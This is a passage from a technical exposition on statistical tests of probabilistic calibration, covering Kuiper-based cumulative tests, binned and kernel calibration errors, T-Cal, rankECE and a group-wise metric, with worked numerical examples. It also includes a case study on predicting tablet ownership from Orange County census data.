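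For large ratios, the Kuiper p-value is about four times the other p-value because the interval is chosen after seeing the data. By symmetry, a Brownian path that reaches some height is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of reaching that height is twice the chance of finishing above it. Choosing the end of the interval after seeing the data therefore doubles the tail probability, and choosing the start doubles it again.

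### Small samples, rare events and ties

The p-values are exact only in the limit of a large sample. Tygert (2023) checked them on 100,000 simulated data sets from calibrated models at each of three sample sizes, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with three different patterns of scores. The p-values were somewhat too large on average, most of all with 100 cases, because a walk with finite steps misses the peaks that a continuous path would reach between steps. A test that uses these p-values therefore rejects calibrated models less often than intended. For scores near 0.5, the average ratio is 1.50 with 100 cases and 1.56 with 1,000, rather than 1.60.

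With very few cases, the difference is large. The eight cases above have only 256 possible patterns of outcomes. Adding up the probabilities of all patterns with a statistic of at least 0.2875 gives an exact p-value of 0.108, about half the large-sample figure of 0.21. When there are too many patterns to enumerate, the coin-tossing simulation described earlier can replace the large-sample formula, and it works for any sample size and any scores.

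Tygert's theorem assumes independent outcomes and distinct scores. It also requires each case's share of the total variance to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which rules out samples dominated by a few heavily weighted cases. Finally, it limits the average cubed size of each residual relative to its variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, this excludes scores that approach 0 or 1 as the sample grows.

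The last condition is stricter than necessary. Some of Tygert's simulations use scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the p-values still behave well. With equal weights, it is enough that the total Σ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) keeps growing, because no residual is larger than 1. For rare events this total is roughly the expected number of events, and when it is small the formula can give p-values that are too small. Suppose 10,000 cases all have scores close to 0.0001, so the expected number of events is about one. If five or more events happen, the ratio is at least 4, and the formula gives a p-value of 0.00025 or less. But under a calibrated model, the probability of five or more events is 0.0037, about 14 times as large.

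Tied scores leave the order of the cases undetermined. Tygert describes resolving this by putting tied cases in random order or by merging them into a single step with their average outcome and combined weight. The choice can change the p-value a little. One of Tygert's examples compares satellite internet access in Napa County, California, with the statewide rate at the same household income. Its p-value was 0.096 with random ordering and 0.139 with merging.

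Merging becomes a problem when there are only a few distinct scores. If all cases share one score, the walk has a single step and H is the absolute mean residual. A ratio of 2 then has a p-value of 0.046, while the Kuiper table gives 0.18. Simulating the merged statistic gives the correct p-value here too.

### What the statistic estimates

As the sample grows, H approaches what Rossellini and colleagues call the cutoff calibration error:

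cutoff error = sup_I | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I} ] |

The supremum, sup, is over all intervals I, and the last factor is 1 if the score is in I and 0 otherwise. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity interval-restricted calibration error in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, and others call it proper calibration.

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if a finite sample can estimate it reliably, and they prove that the cutoff error qualifies. For any model and any population, with independent cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

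| H − cutoff error | ≤ (20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

No estimator of ECE can have such a guarantee when scores are continuous, as the billion-case list showed. ECE can fit noise much more closely than a measure based on intervals can. The ℓ1-ECE is the largest possible value of E[w(f(X))(Y − f(X))] when the weight w may be any number from −1 to 1 at each score. In a sample without ties, those weights can match the sign of every residual. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.5, the resulting estimate is about 0.5, all of it due to noise. Intervals are much less flexible, because an interval that contains the first and third of three neighbouring cases must also contain the second.

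Gopalan and colleagues express this through the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points from which a family of sets can pick out every possible subset. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals and infinite for arbitrary sets of scores.

The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a binned ECE whose number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size n. The binned ECE's error shrinks only as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

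The constant in the bound is too large for everyday use. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 22.4/√n, which exceeds 1 for samples below 500. Reducing it to 0.05 requires about 200,000 cases. The bound has to hold for the worst possible population, and typical errors are far smaller. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.5, H is below 1.25/√n, about 1/18 of the bound, in about 95% of large samples.

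Rossellini and colleagues also want a measure to be actionable, so that a small value guarantees good decisions. The person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.1 might have done better to carry it whenever the forecast is at least 0.06. These two rules differ only on days with forecasts between 0.06 and 0.1, so the possible improvement depends on the residuals in that interval and cannot exceed the cutoff error. The same argument applies to any other cutoff. If reversed rules are also allowed (carrying the umbrella only when the forecast is low), the rules can differ on two intervals, and the limit is twice the cutoff error.

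The earlier model with scores of 0.749 and 0.751 comes very close to this limit. Its cutoff error is 0.75 × 0.251 = 0.188, from the three quarters of the population who have score 0.749 and always have the event. Suppose the loss is 0.75 for acting without need and 0.25 for failing to act when needed, so that the right cutoff for a calibrated model is 0.75. Anyone who follows the scores gets every case wrong, with an average loss of 0.375. The reversed rule has no loss, so the possible reduction is 0.375, just under twice the cutoff error, which is 0.3765.

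Rossellini and colleagues use a similar example against another testable measure, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the model calibrated. Here it is at most 0.001, because changing every score to 0.75 would calibrate the model. A model can therefore have a tiny distance from calibration and still lead to very bad decisions.

### Size and evidence

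H estimates the size of the miscalibration, and H/σ measures the strength of the evidence for it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues report H = 0.023 for a simulated data set of 32,768 cases and H = 0.067 for 1,300 ImageNet images of huskies. H is about three times as large for the huskies, but H/σ is only 5.2, compared with 10.2 for the much larger simulated sample.

H also combines the size of an error with the number of cases it affects, because the sum covers one interval but is divided by the size of the whole sample. A value of 0.02 could come from an error of 2 percentage points for all cases or 20 points for a tenth of them. Dividing H by the worst interval's share of the cases gives the mean residual within that interval, which is 0.2875/0.75 = 0.38 in the example with eight cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the raw values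 can look small even when the evidence of miscalibration is strong.

H is also biased upward, because a range can't be negative. For a calibrated model with scores near 0.5, it averages about 0.025 with 1,000 cases and 0.008 with 10,000, so values of that size are not by themselves evidence of miscalibration. These averages are a little over 60% of the figures given earlier for binned ECE with ten bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues write that their cumulative metrics have no bias like that of binned ECE, which is right only in the sense that the bias goes to zero as the sample grows, with no bins to choose.

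### Comparison with binned ECE

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that binned ECE has a noise floor, the permanent bias described earlier, if the number of cases per bin stays fixed as the sample grows. In simulations with 16 cases per bin, the binned errors of calibrated and miscalibrated models stayed in a similar range as the sample grew, while the Kuiper statistic fell towards zero for the calibrated models and stayed well above zero for the miscalibrated ones.

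A tester could simulate the null distribution of the binned ECE to allow for the noise floor, but the squared version with small bins of fixed size still cannot detect some errors. Suppose all scores are close to 0.1 but the true rate is 0.047. In bins of 16, the squared gap between score and rate adds 0.0028 to the expected error. But outcomes with a rate of 0.047 also vary less than outcomes with a rate of 0.1, which lowers the expected error by the same amount. The expected value is 0.0056, the same as for a calibrated model, so more data do not help. By contrast, the cutoff error is 0.053, which reaches the 5% threshold of the Kuiper test at about 200 cases.

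All these results are for the uncorrected binned ECE, and the debiased estimators described earlier remove much of the disadvantage.

Tests on real images show how much the choice of bins can matter. The tests used a standard classifier, ResNet18, with the probability of its top answer as the score and whether that answer was correct as the outcome. For the 1,300 images of night snakes, the binned ECE ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the number of bins. The Kuiper statistic, which requires no choice of bins, was 0.083, or 6.8σ, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. For all 1.28 million images together, the binned ECE stayed between about 0.05 and 0.06 as the number of bins varied.

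The authors conclude that practitioners should probably adopt the cumulative approach as standard. Guy and colleagues follow that advice when they measure calibration across many groups.

### Errors that alternate

The Kuiper statistic is poor at detecting errors that switch rapidly between positive and negative as the score rises, because it adds up residuals over a continuous interval, where such errors largely cancel.

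Suppose the residual function r, the true outcome rate minus the score, changes sign m times over the score range. This divides the range into m + 1 intervals, in each of which all errors have the same sign. The ℓ1-ECE is the sum of the absolute contributions of these intervals, and none of them can exceed the cutoff error. Therefore

ℓ1-ECE/(m + 1) ≤ cutoff error ≤ ℓ1-ECE

The cutoff error equals the ECE if all errors have the same sign, and is at least half the ECE if the sign changes once.

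When predictions are overconfident, high scores are too high and low scores too low, so the difference between score and true rate typically changes sign once. The cutoff error seems able to detect this, although Bairaktari and colleagues suggest that a measure limited to monotone changes of the predictions, as the cutoff error is, would miss systematic over- or underconfidence. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true rate is always halfway between the score and 0.5, the ECE is 0.125 and the cutoff error is 0.0625. Moving every score halfway to 0.5, which is a monotone change, would correct the overconfidence.

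Their objection is much stronger for rapid alternation. In the pattern from Chatterjee and Barber, the true rate alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score, with 25 cycles. The ℓ1-ECE is 0.2, but if the scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, each interval of one sign holds only a fiftieth of the cases, so the cutoff error is 0.004. It takes about 86,000 cases for 2.5σ to shrink to that size. If the errors were all positive, 34 cases would be enough. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the statistic can detect any fixed miscalibration given enough cases, but the number needed can be very large.

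Rossellini and colleagues give a milder example. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the true rate rises in N equal steps. The cutoff error is 1/(8N²) and the ECE is 1/(4N). With ten steps, everyone with a score between 0.3 and 0.4 has a true rate of 0.35, the cutoff error is 0.00125, and the ECE is 0.025. The Kuiper statistic would almost certainly miss this pattern in a sample of a few thousand, though no score is wrong by more than 5 percentage points.

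Whether alternating errors matter depends on who uses the scores. With 25 cycles, a decision cutoff of 0.5, and a loss of 0.5 for each missed event or needless action, someone who knew the whole pattern could lower their average loss by 0.033. Someone who could only change the cutoff could lower it by at most 0.004. Rossellini and colleagues argue that allowing only a new cutoff is the right standard, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues reply that limiting the permitted corrections is arbitrary and depends on assumptions about the model's errors that are hard to verify.

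Gopalan and colleagues study a compromise that allows corrections whose decision regions consist of up to r separate intervals. In the example with 25 cycles, adding the residuals over the 25 intervals with positive errors gives 0.1 instead of 0.004. But a larger r makes it easier to fit noise, so the search needs more data.

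## Other tests of calibration and what each can detect

The Kuiper statistic needs far more data than several other statistics to detect errors that alternate in sign. Most of these others have no universal table of p-values, because their null distributions depend on the scores, but simulation can provide p-values for any statistic.

### Redrawing the outcomes

The coin-tossing simulation described earlier keeps the observed scores and redraws only the outcomes. Each redraw gives an artificial value of the statistic, and after N redraws the p-value is

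p = (1 + number of artificial values at least as large as the real one) / (N + 1)

If 12 of 999 artificial values are at least as large as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

If the model is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the real outcomes are also coin tosses with these probabilities. The real value and the N artificial values then come from the same distribution, so the real one is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 19 redraws, it is the largest of the 20 values with probability 1/20, for any sample size. Ties count against rejection, so they can only make false rejections rarer. More redraws reduce the random variation in the p-value. With 999, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007.

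This gives binned ECE the null distribution it lacks. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and 100 bins, a measured ECE of 0.12 is no evidence of miscalibration, but 0.15 is strong evidence.

Bröcker and Smith introduced an older method, consistency resampling, in 2007 to put error bars on calibration plots. It draws n scores with replacement from the observed ones, then simulates an outcome for each from its score. The artificial samples contain some scores several times and others not at all, so the ranking argument no longer applies. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, tested the method with binned ECE on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 250 cases and ten classes. It rejected a calibrated model more often than the significance level allows. But Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, found no significant difference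 between the two methods, and both had Type I error rates close to 5%.

Nearly empty bins may explain the discrepancy. If a bin holds a single case with score 0.5, its gap in the real sample is always 0.5. In a resampled data set, the case may be missing, or it may appear several times with outcomes that partly cancel, so its average contribution to the binned ECE is about a third lower. The resampled values are then too low, which makes the real one look too high. In a bin of 100 cases, the reduction is only about 0.1%. With ten classes, the bins divide a nine-dimensional space, and many will hold only one or two cases. Lee and colleagues used a debiased statistic, which averages zero under either method. Redrawing only the outcomes avoids the problem and takes no more work.

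The redrawing argument also has a population version. In *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) note that a model is calibrated exactly when the pair (score, real outcome) has the same distribution as the pair (score, outcome drawn from the model). Any test of whether two samples come from the same distribution can therefore test calibration. Lee and colleagues tried this, keeping the real outcomes for half of the cases and redrawing them from the model for the other half. In their simulations, this test had less power than a direct test because it splits the sample.

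### From bins to kernels

Hosmer and Lemeshow published a well-known early test in 1980 to check logistic regression models. It compares the observed number of events in each bin, Oₖ, with the expected number, Eₖ, which is the sum of the scores:

HL = Σₖ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / ( nₖ f̄ₖ(1 − f̄ₖ) )

If the model is calibrated, each term is roughly the square of a standard normal variable, and on data not used to fit the model, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin. In the earlier example with 500 cases in three bins, the terms are 3.1, 2.0 and 6.3, and the p-value is about 0.01. Like binned ECE, the test depends on the choice of bins and misses errors that cancel within a bin.

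A kernel test replaces the bins with a weight that declines gradually as two scores move apart. For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared kernel calibration error (SKCE) is, up to a constant factor,

SKCE = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{i<j} k(fᵢ, fⱼ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)(yⱼ − fⱼ)

The sum covers all pairs of cases, and k is the kernel, for example exp(−|fᵢ − fⱼ|/ν). With a width ν of 0.1, two cases whose scores differ by 0.1 have weight 0.37, and two whose scores differ by 0.5 have weight 0.007. If the model is calibrated, the residuals of different cases are independent and average zero, so the SKCE also averages zero. The SKCE is positive if cases with similar scores tend to have residuals of the same sign. For this kernel and many others, the population value is zero only if the model is calibrated.

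In their 2019 paper, Widmann and colleagues give three ways to get a p-value. The first is a bound that holds for every sample size and population, but it is very loose. With 250 cases, the SKCE must exceed 0.22 for significance at the 5% level. A uniform error of δ gives an expected SKCE of at most δ², so the error would have to be at least about 0.47 for the expected SKCE to reach that threshold. The second method averages over 125 separate pairs of cases instead of all 31,125. This average is quick to compute and approximately normal in large samples, but it discards most of the information. The third method uses all the pairs and approximates the statistic's more complicated null distribution with a bootstrap.

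They compared the methods on one calibrated and two miscalibrated models. In one miscalibrated model, half of the labels were drawn from the predicted probabilities and the other half were always the first class. In the other, the labels did not depend on the predictions. The test based on the bound had little power, while the full statistic with the bootstrap had high power and kept its Type I error close to the chosen level. Both miscalibrated models had large errors, so the results give little evidence of how well the methods detect small ones. The width of the kernel also matters, but they left its effect to later work.

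### T-Cal and the role of smoothness

T-Cal returns to bins but chooses their number to suit the sample size and the smoothness of the error. With U for a case's residual and Ūₖ for the mean residual in bin k, its statistic is

T = Σₖ (nₖ/n) [ Ūₖ² − (1/nₖ²) Σ Uᵢ² ]

The inner sum runs over the cases in the bin. This is the estimator on which Sun and colleagues base their confidence interval, except that it divides by nₖ instead of nₖ − 1. It therefore averages zero for a calibrated model.

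How small an error T-Cal can detect depends on a smoothness parameter s. For s up to 1, the residual function r must satisfy

|r(v) − r(v′)| ≤ L |v − v′|^s

for some constant L. When s is 1, this is the bounded rate of change discussed earlier. Smaller values allow sharper local changes, and values above 1 also require the slope of r to change gradually. Lee and colleagues prove that T-Cal reliably detects an ℓ1-ECE, or a square root of the ℓ2-ECE, above

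c · n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1))

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of classes (not bins), and c does not depend on n. For yes-or-no outcomes K is 2, so with s = 1 the limit shrinks as n^(−2/5). Halving it then takes about 5.7 times as much data, or 8 times as much if s = 1/2. With ten classes and s = 1, halving the limit takes about 90 times as much data, so testing all the probabilities of a classifier with many classes is rarely practical.

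The matching number of bins for two classes is n^(2/(4s+1)). For 10,000 cases, this is 39 bins if s is 1 and 464 if s is 1/2. The guarantee on power also assumes that scores are spread over the whole range without large gaps or clusters. Image classifiers tend to violate this because their scores cluster near 1. The test controls Type I error without either assumption.

No other test can improve on this rate for every residual function of the given smoothness. To prove this, we divide the score range into m intervals and raise or lower the true rate in each by about h, choosing the direction at random. Because the signs are unknown, a test has to square each interval's mean residual before adding them up. If we divide each square by its variance, the errors raise the total by about nh², ignoring constants, while chance makes it vary by about √m. Detection therefore requires nh² to exceed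 √m. But the smoothness condition limits an error that rises and falls within an interval of width 1/m to a size of about 1/m^s. Setting h = 1/m^s and nh² = √m gives h = n^(−2s/(4s+1)), which is the rate above for two classes.

Without a smoothness requirement on r, the intervals can be arbitrarily narrow. Lee and colleagues prove that if r only has to be continuous, no test at the 5% level can guarantee more than 5% power against an ECE of 0.1, however large the sample, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

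Since s is unknown, an adaptive version of T-Cal tries 2, 4, 8 and so on up to a very large number of bins, and divides the significance level by the number of tries. With 10,000 cases and two classes, there are 24 tries, each at a level of about 0.002. This worsens the theoretical rate modestly, by as much as losing about two thirds of the sample would. The published threshold is cautious, and the authors recommend using a simulated threshold instead.

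They also applied adaptive T-Cal to image classifiers, using the probability of the top answer as the score. On the same 8,000 images, MobileNet-v2 had a binned ECE of 1.76% after one correction method and 1.69% after another. T-Cal rejected calibration only for the version with the smaller binned ECE. The noise in binned ECE varies with the scores, so a larger binned ECE isn't always stronger evidence of miscalibration.

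### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

The rankECE statistic of Chatterjee and Barber needs no bins or kernel width. Sort the cases by score, multiply each residual by the next one, and divide the sum by n:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ UᵢUᵢ₊₁

The eight cases in the earlier Kuiper example have residuals −0.1, −0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The seven products of adjacent residuals add up to 0.74, and dividing by the eight cases gives a rankECE of 0.0925.

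The expected value of rankECE is at most the ℓ2-ECE. Given the scores, the expected product of two neighbouring residuals is r(fᵢ)r(fᵢ₊₁). The product of two numbers is at most the average of their squares, so the expected sum of products is at most the sum of r(fᵢ)² over all cases. In a single sample, rankECE can still exceed the true ℓ2-ECE by chance.

Chatterjee and Barber give two tests, and both assume that no scores are tied. The Gaussian test uses the fact that, for a calibrated model and a large sample,

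√n · rankECE / √( (1/n) Σ fᵢ²(1 − fᵢ)² )

is approximately standard normal. It rejects at the 5% level if this ratio exceeds 1.645. The finite-sample test is valid for any n from 4 upwards, but its threshold is higher. With 1,000 cases and scores near 0.5, rankECE must exceed 0.013 in the Gaussian test and 0.033 in the finite-sample test. Those values correspond to uniform errors of about 0.11 and 0.18. The redrawing method would also be valid at any sample size, without the higher threshold.

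In simulations with up to several hundred cases, the Gaussian test had about as much power as the full kernel test, and the finite-sample test did at least as well as the kernel test on separate pairs. With 500 cases, the Gaussian test took 0.025 milliseconds on a laptop, while the full kernel test with 100 bootstrap samples took 60 milliseconds. However, the simulated models were badly miscalibrated. In one, the true rate at score v was v − v⁴, so cases scored 0.9 had a true rate of 0.24.

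RankECE is relatively weak at detecting small, smooth errors. A uniform error of δ raises it by δ², while its noise shrinks only as 1/√n. The smallest detectable error therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4), so detecting an error half as large takes 16 times as much data.

### Distance to calibration

Another approach measures how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated, using the distance from calibration defined earlier. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) tests a variant called the lower distance to calibration, from 2023 work by Błasiok and colleagues. This distance depends only on the scores and outcomes, not on the features of the cases. It also allows random changes, so two cases with the same score can receive different new scores.

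The distance is awkward to compute directly, but the smooth calibration error always agrees with it to within a constant factor:

smooth calibration error = sup_w | E[ w(f(X)) (Y − f(X)) ] |

The weight w must stay between −1 and 1 and cannot change faster than the score. The ℓ1-ECE has the same form but does not limit how fast w changes.

In the earlier model with scores of 0.749 and 0.751, the errors in the two groups have opposite signs, and that limit lets w change by only 0.002 between them. The smooth calibration error is therefore about 0.0009, while the cutoff error is 0.188. The Kuiper test would detect this miscalibration with a few dozen cases, but a test based on the smooth calibration error would need roughly a million. Whether this low sensitivity is a defect depends on whether anyone will act on the scores at a cutoff of 0.75.

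To compute the smooth calibration error of a sample, we choose a weight for each case to maximize the weighted sum of residuals. The weights of any two cases may differ by no more than their scores do, which gives about 50 million constraints for 10,000 cases. Hu and colleagues observe that constraining only neighbouring scores is enough, because the other constraints then follow. This leaves 9,999 constraints and turns the problem into a minimum-cost flow problem on a simple network. Their algorithm solves it exactly in time proportional to n log² n, which is nearly linear in the number of cases n.

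With n cases, this test can distinguish a calibrated model from one whose distance is above a constant times 1/√n, and no test can improve on that order. The formal guarantee is a correct answer with probability at least 2/3, but the redrawing method can set the Type I error to 5%. Detecting a distance of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. Hu and colleagues prove that detecting a value of ε for several versions of ECE, including a binned one, takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 cases. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 cases instead of 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The random-sign argument also gives an exponent of 2.5 when s = 1. The errors in that argument are hard to detect, but they contribute little to the distance because small changes to the scores can remove them.

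### A uniform error and an alternating one

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. In one population the true rate is always 0.1 above the score. In another it alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below, completing 25 cycles. The ℓ1-ECE is 0.1 in both. The table gives the approximate number of cases that each test needs for 50% power at the 5% level:

| Test | Uniform error | Alternating error |
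|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | 85 | never |
| Kuiper statistic | 90 | 80,000 |
| Smooth calibration error | 90 | about a million |
| SKCE, kernel width 0.1 | 110 | 45,000 |
| SKCE, kernel width 0.01 | 240 | 2,100 |
| T-Cal statistic, 10 bins | 210 | 5,100 |
| T-Cal statistic, 100 bins | 600 | 600 |
| rankECE | 1,300 | 1,500 |

(The earlier figure of 86,000 cases for the Kuiper statistic, with errors twice as large, came from a stricter condition, that the cutoff error alone reach 2.5σ. In practice noise adds to it.)

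SKCE, T-Cal and rankECE all add up products of residuals from pairs of cases. With 1,000 cases there are 499,500 pairs. SKCE with a wide kernel gives weight to most of them, T-Cal with 100 equal bins uses 4,500, and rankECE uses 999. Pairs with distant predictions are useful when the error has the same sign everywhere, because every product is then positive on average. When the sign alternates, the products from distant pairs cancel and only close pairs help. A test that is good at detecting rapid alternation therefore has less power against errors that keep the same sign.

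The 100 bins do well in both columns partly because their edges happen to fall where the error changes sign. A tester who doesn't know the pattern could use adaptive T-Cal and accept its stricter thresholds. The rankECE statistic doesn't require choosing bins, but it also fails when the error alternates more times than there are cases, because neighbouring scores then fall in different cycles.

Lee and colleagues found the same effect of resolution in simulations with a rapidly alternating calibration error and samples of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases. T-Cal, which uses narrower bins for larger samples, detected finer alternation as the sample grew. A binned ECE with a fixed number of bins did not improve with more data. A classical test that fits a logistic curve to the outcomes and checks its slope and intercept did not improve either, because a smooth curve passes through the middle of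 the oscillations.

### What a failure to reject means

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the test had little power. With 500 cases, rankECE would miss the uniform error of 0.1 about three times in four, while the mean residual would detect it almost every time. But the mean residual would miss the alternating error however large the sample. A report that a model "passed" a calibration test is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test, the sample size and the smallest error the test was likely to detect. Lee and colleagues print "accept" in their tables for models that T-Cal did not reject, but they stress that this means only a lack of significant evidence of miscalibration.

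Rejection can be just as uninformative in a large sample, because almost every model has some small error. It is often more useful to test whether the error is at most some tolerable amount c.

Suppose 10,000 cases all have score 0.5 and 52% of them have the event. The mean residual is 0.02, or four standard deviations, which is very strong evidence against an error of zero. To test whether the error is at most 0.01, compare the result with a true rate of 0.51, the least favourable rate that the hypothesis allows. The result is two standard deviations from that rate, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023. There is no evidence against an error of at most 0.02.

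When scores vary, allowing a tolerance makes the null distribution harder to find, because the scores no longer determine the probability of every outcome. Many sets of true rates satisfy the hypothesis, and a valid test must allow for the one most likely to produce a large statistic.

Lee and colleagues extend T-Cal to allow for small errors, but the tolerance in their theorem must shrink as the sample grows, at the same rate as the detection limit. With s = 1 and two classes, 100 times as much data makes the tolerance about six times smaller. The extension therefore can't test a fixed requirement such as "at most 0.02".

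Hu and colleagues give a fast test for the lower distance to calibration that allows a fixed tolerance. With a large enough sample, it can separate models with a distance of at most ε₂ from those with a distance of at least ε₁, provided that ε₁ is at least four times ε₂. For example, it can separate 0.01 from 0.04, with no guarantee for models in between. The factor of four arises because the test uses the smooth calibration error, which only approximates the distance. A slower algorithm estimates the distance directly, so ε₁ need only exceed ε₂ by an amount on the order of 1/√n.

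The rankECE statistic can also test whether the ℓ2-ECE is within a fixed tolerance, because the expected value of rankECE is never larger than the ℓ2-ECE. Chatterjee and Barber prove a bound showing that, for every population, rankECE from 10,000 cases is within 0.031 of its expected value with 95% probability. A tester can therefore reject the hypothesis that the ℓ2-ECE is at most 0.0004, equivalent to a uniform error of 0.02, if rankECE exceeds 0.0314. But a uniform error would have to be about 0.18 to reach that threshold.

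The Kuiper statistic H gives a sharper test for the cutoff error. H differs from the cutoff error at the observed scores by at most the range of the noise in the running total. That range is below 1.25/√n in at least 95% of large samples, whatever the true rates are. We can reject the hypothesis that the cutoff error is at most c if H exceeds c + 1.25/√n. With 10,000 cases and c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.0325.

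To get evidence that the error is below c, we need to test the null hypothesis that it is at least c, so that rejecting the hypothesis supports good calibration. Failing to reject the hypothesis that the error is at most c is not such evidence. We can use the same noise limit for this test. If H is 0.01 with 10,000 cases, the cutoff error at the observed scores is below 0.0225 with 95% confidence. Because of the billion-case list, no test of this kind is useful for the ECE of a model with continuous scores unless we assume some smoothness.

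## Taking the maximum over groups, scaled by noise

The Kuiper statistic H measures the calibration of a single set of cases. Guy and colleagues extend it to many overlapping groups by computing it in each group, adjusting each value for noise and reporting the largest.

### The metric

Number the groups 1, 2, 3 and so on, and call the full population group 0. If Hₖ is the Kuiper statistic for the cases in group k and σₖ is their null standard deviation, the metric is

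M = maxₖ Hₖ σ₀/σₖ

Dividing by σₖ gives the standardised Kuiper statistic, which has roughly the same null distribution in large and small groups. The largest value belongs to the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration. Multiplying by σ₀, which is the same for every group, puts the result back into the units of the Kuiper statistic without changing which group has the largest value. The full population contributes H₀, so M is never smaller than H₀.

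When groups have similar scores, σ₀/σₖ is about the square root of the group's share of the cases, so the statistic is halved for a group with a quarter of the cases and divided by 10 for a group with 1%.

Suppose 10,000 cases have scores near 0.5. The scores are 0.10 too low for a group of 2,500 and correct for everyone else, including a group of 10. One possible sample gives these values:

| Group | Cases | Hₖ | σₖ | Hₖ/σₖ | Hₖσ₀/σₖ |
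|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full population | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Miscalibrated group | 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Small calibrated group | 10 | 0.40 | 0.158 | 2.5 | 0.013 |

M is 0.05 and comes from the group with the real error. The unscaled maximum is 0.40 and comes from chance.

Values of H like 0.40 are common when there are many small groups. H averages 0.21 in a calibrated group of 10 cases with scores near 0.5, compared with 0.008 in a group of 10,000. In the group of 10, H reaches 0.40 with probability 2.7%, for instance when eight cases in a row have the same outcome. Among 100 separate groups of this size, at least one will reach 0.40 in 94% of samples. An unscaled maximum over groups of very different sizes will therefore usually come from one of the smallest, whether or not the model is miscalibrated there.

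Guy and colleagues describe M as an effect size on the same 0 to 1 scale as the Kuiper statistic. This is right if the groups have similar scores, but otherwise M can exceed 1. Suppose half of the cases have a score of 0.5 and the other half have a score of 0.001. Then σ is about eight times as large for the full population as for the low-scoring half. If the event happens to 20% of the low-scoring half, H for that half is 0.2 and M is about 1.6.

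### Generating groups from features

Users can supply their own list of groups. Guy and colleagues also offer a procedure that generates groups from the features by following random paths down a tree:

1. Start with the full population.
2. Pick a feature at random and find the median of its distinct values among the current cases.
3. Toss a coin to decide whether to keep the cases below the median or the rest. The cases that remain form a new group.
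4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until fewer than 10 cases remain. Discard that last group and keep the others on the path.
5. Return to the full population and start another path, until there are 1,000 groups.

If a feature, such as the county someone lives in, has no natural order, the procedure shuffles its categories at the start of each path. It uses only the features, not the outcomes, so each group's statistic keeps its usual null distribution.

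Many of the groups are small. If every split were even, a path through 2,670 cases would produce groups of about 1,335, 668, 334, 167, 83, 42, 21 and 10, so half of them would have fewer than 100 cases. Real splits are often lopsided because they are made at the median of the distinct values, not of the cases. If the number of cars per household runs from 0 to 6, the split is at 3, and most households fall below it.

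A minimum of 10 cases is too low when scores are close to 0 or 1, even with the scaling. If 10 cases all have score 0.01, a single event puts H above 3σ, and this happens in 10% of samples from a calibrated model. Two events put it above 6σ, with probability 0.4%. A list of 1,000 groups could easily include a few that exceed 6σ by chance.

A better minimum would use the sum of f(1 − f) over the group, because this sum determines how reliable the large-sample theory is. Tax and colleagues set a similar minimum when training MCGrad, their method for correcting scores. By default, they require the sum to be at least 20 in every leaf of a tree, to prevent overfitting. The same limit would require a group to have 80 cases if every score were 0.5, or about 2,000 if every score were 0.01.

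### Orange County and California

Guy and colleagues tested the metric on 10,680 households in Orange County, California, from the 2019 American Community Survey. They used 233 features to predict whether a household has a tablet computer, and kept a quarter of the households for testing. Their model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They then recalibrated it by isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the value of the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises.

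| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic, full population | 0.04085 | 0.01379 |
| Its average if the model is calibrated | 0.01609 | 0.01442 |
| M | 0.07251 | 0.04085 |
| Worst standardised group value (M/σ₀) | 7.19 | 4.52 |

(The value 0.04085 appears twice by coincidence.)

After recalibration, the full population's statistic is slightly below the average for a calibrated model, so it shows no sign of miscalibration. The worst group is still at 4.52σ. That would be very strong evidence of miscalibration for a single group named in advance, but it is the largest of about 1,000 values, so its p-value needs a correction.

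Recalibration lowered the full-population statistic by 66% and M by only 44%. Isotonic regression gives the same new score to everyone who had the same old score, so it cannot fix errors that have opposite signs in different groups.

The worst group also became harder to describe. Before recalibration, it came from splits on household income and one of the survey's alternative sets of weights. Afterwards, it came from splits on language, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about a telephone, and two sets of weights. The weights reflect how the survey drew its sample, so nobody would have named either group in advance.

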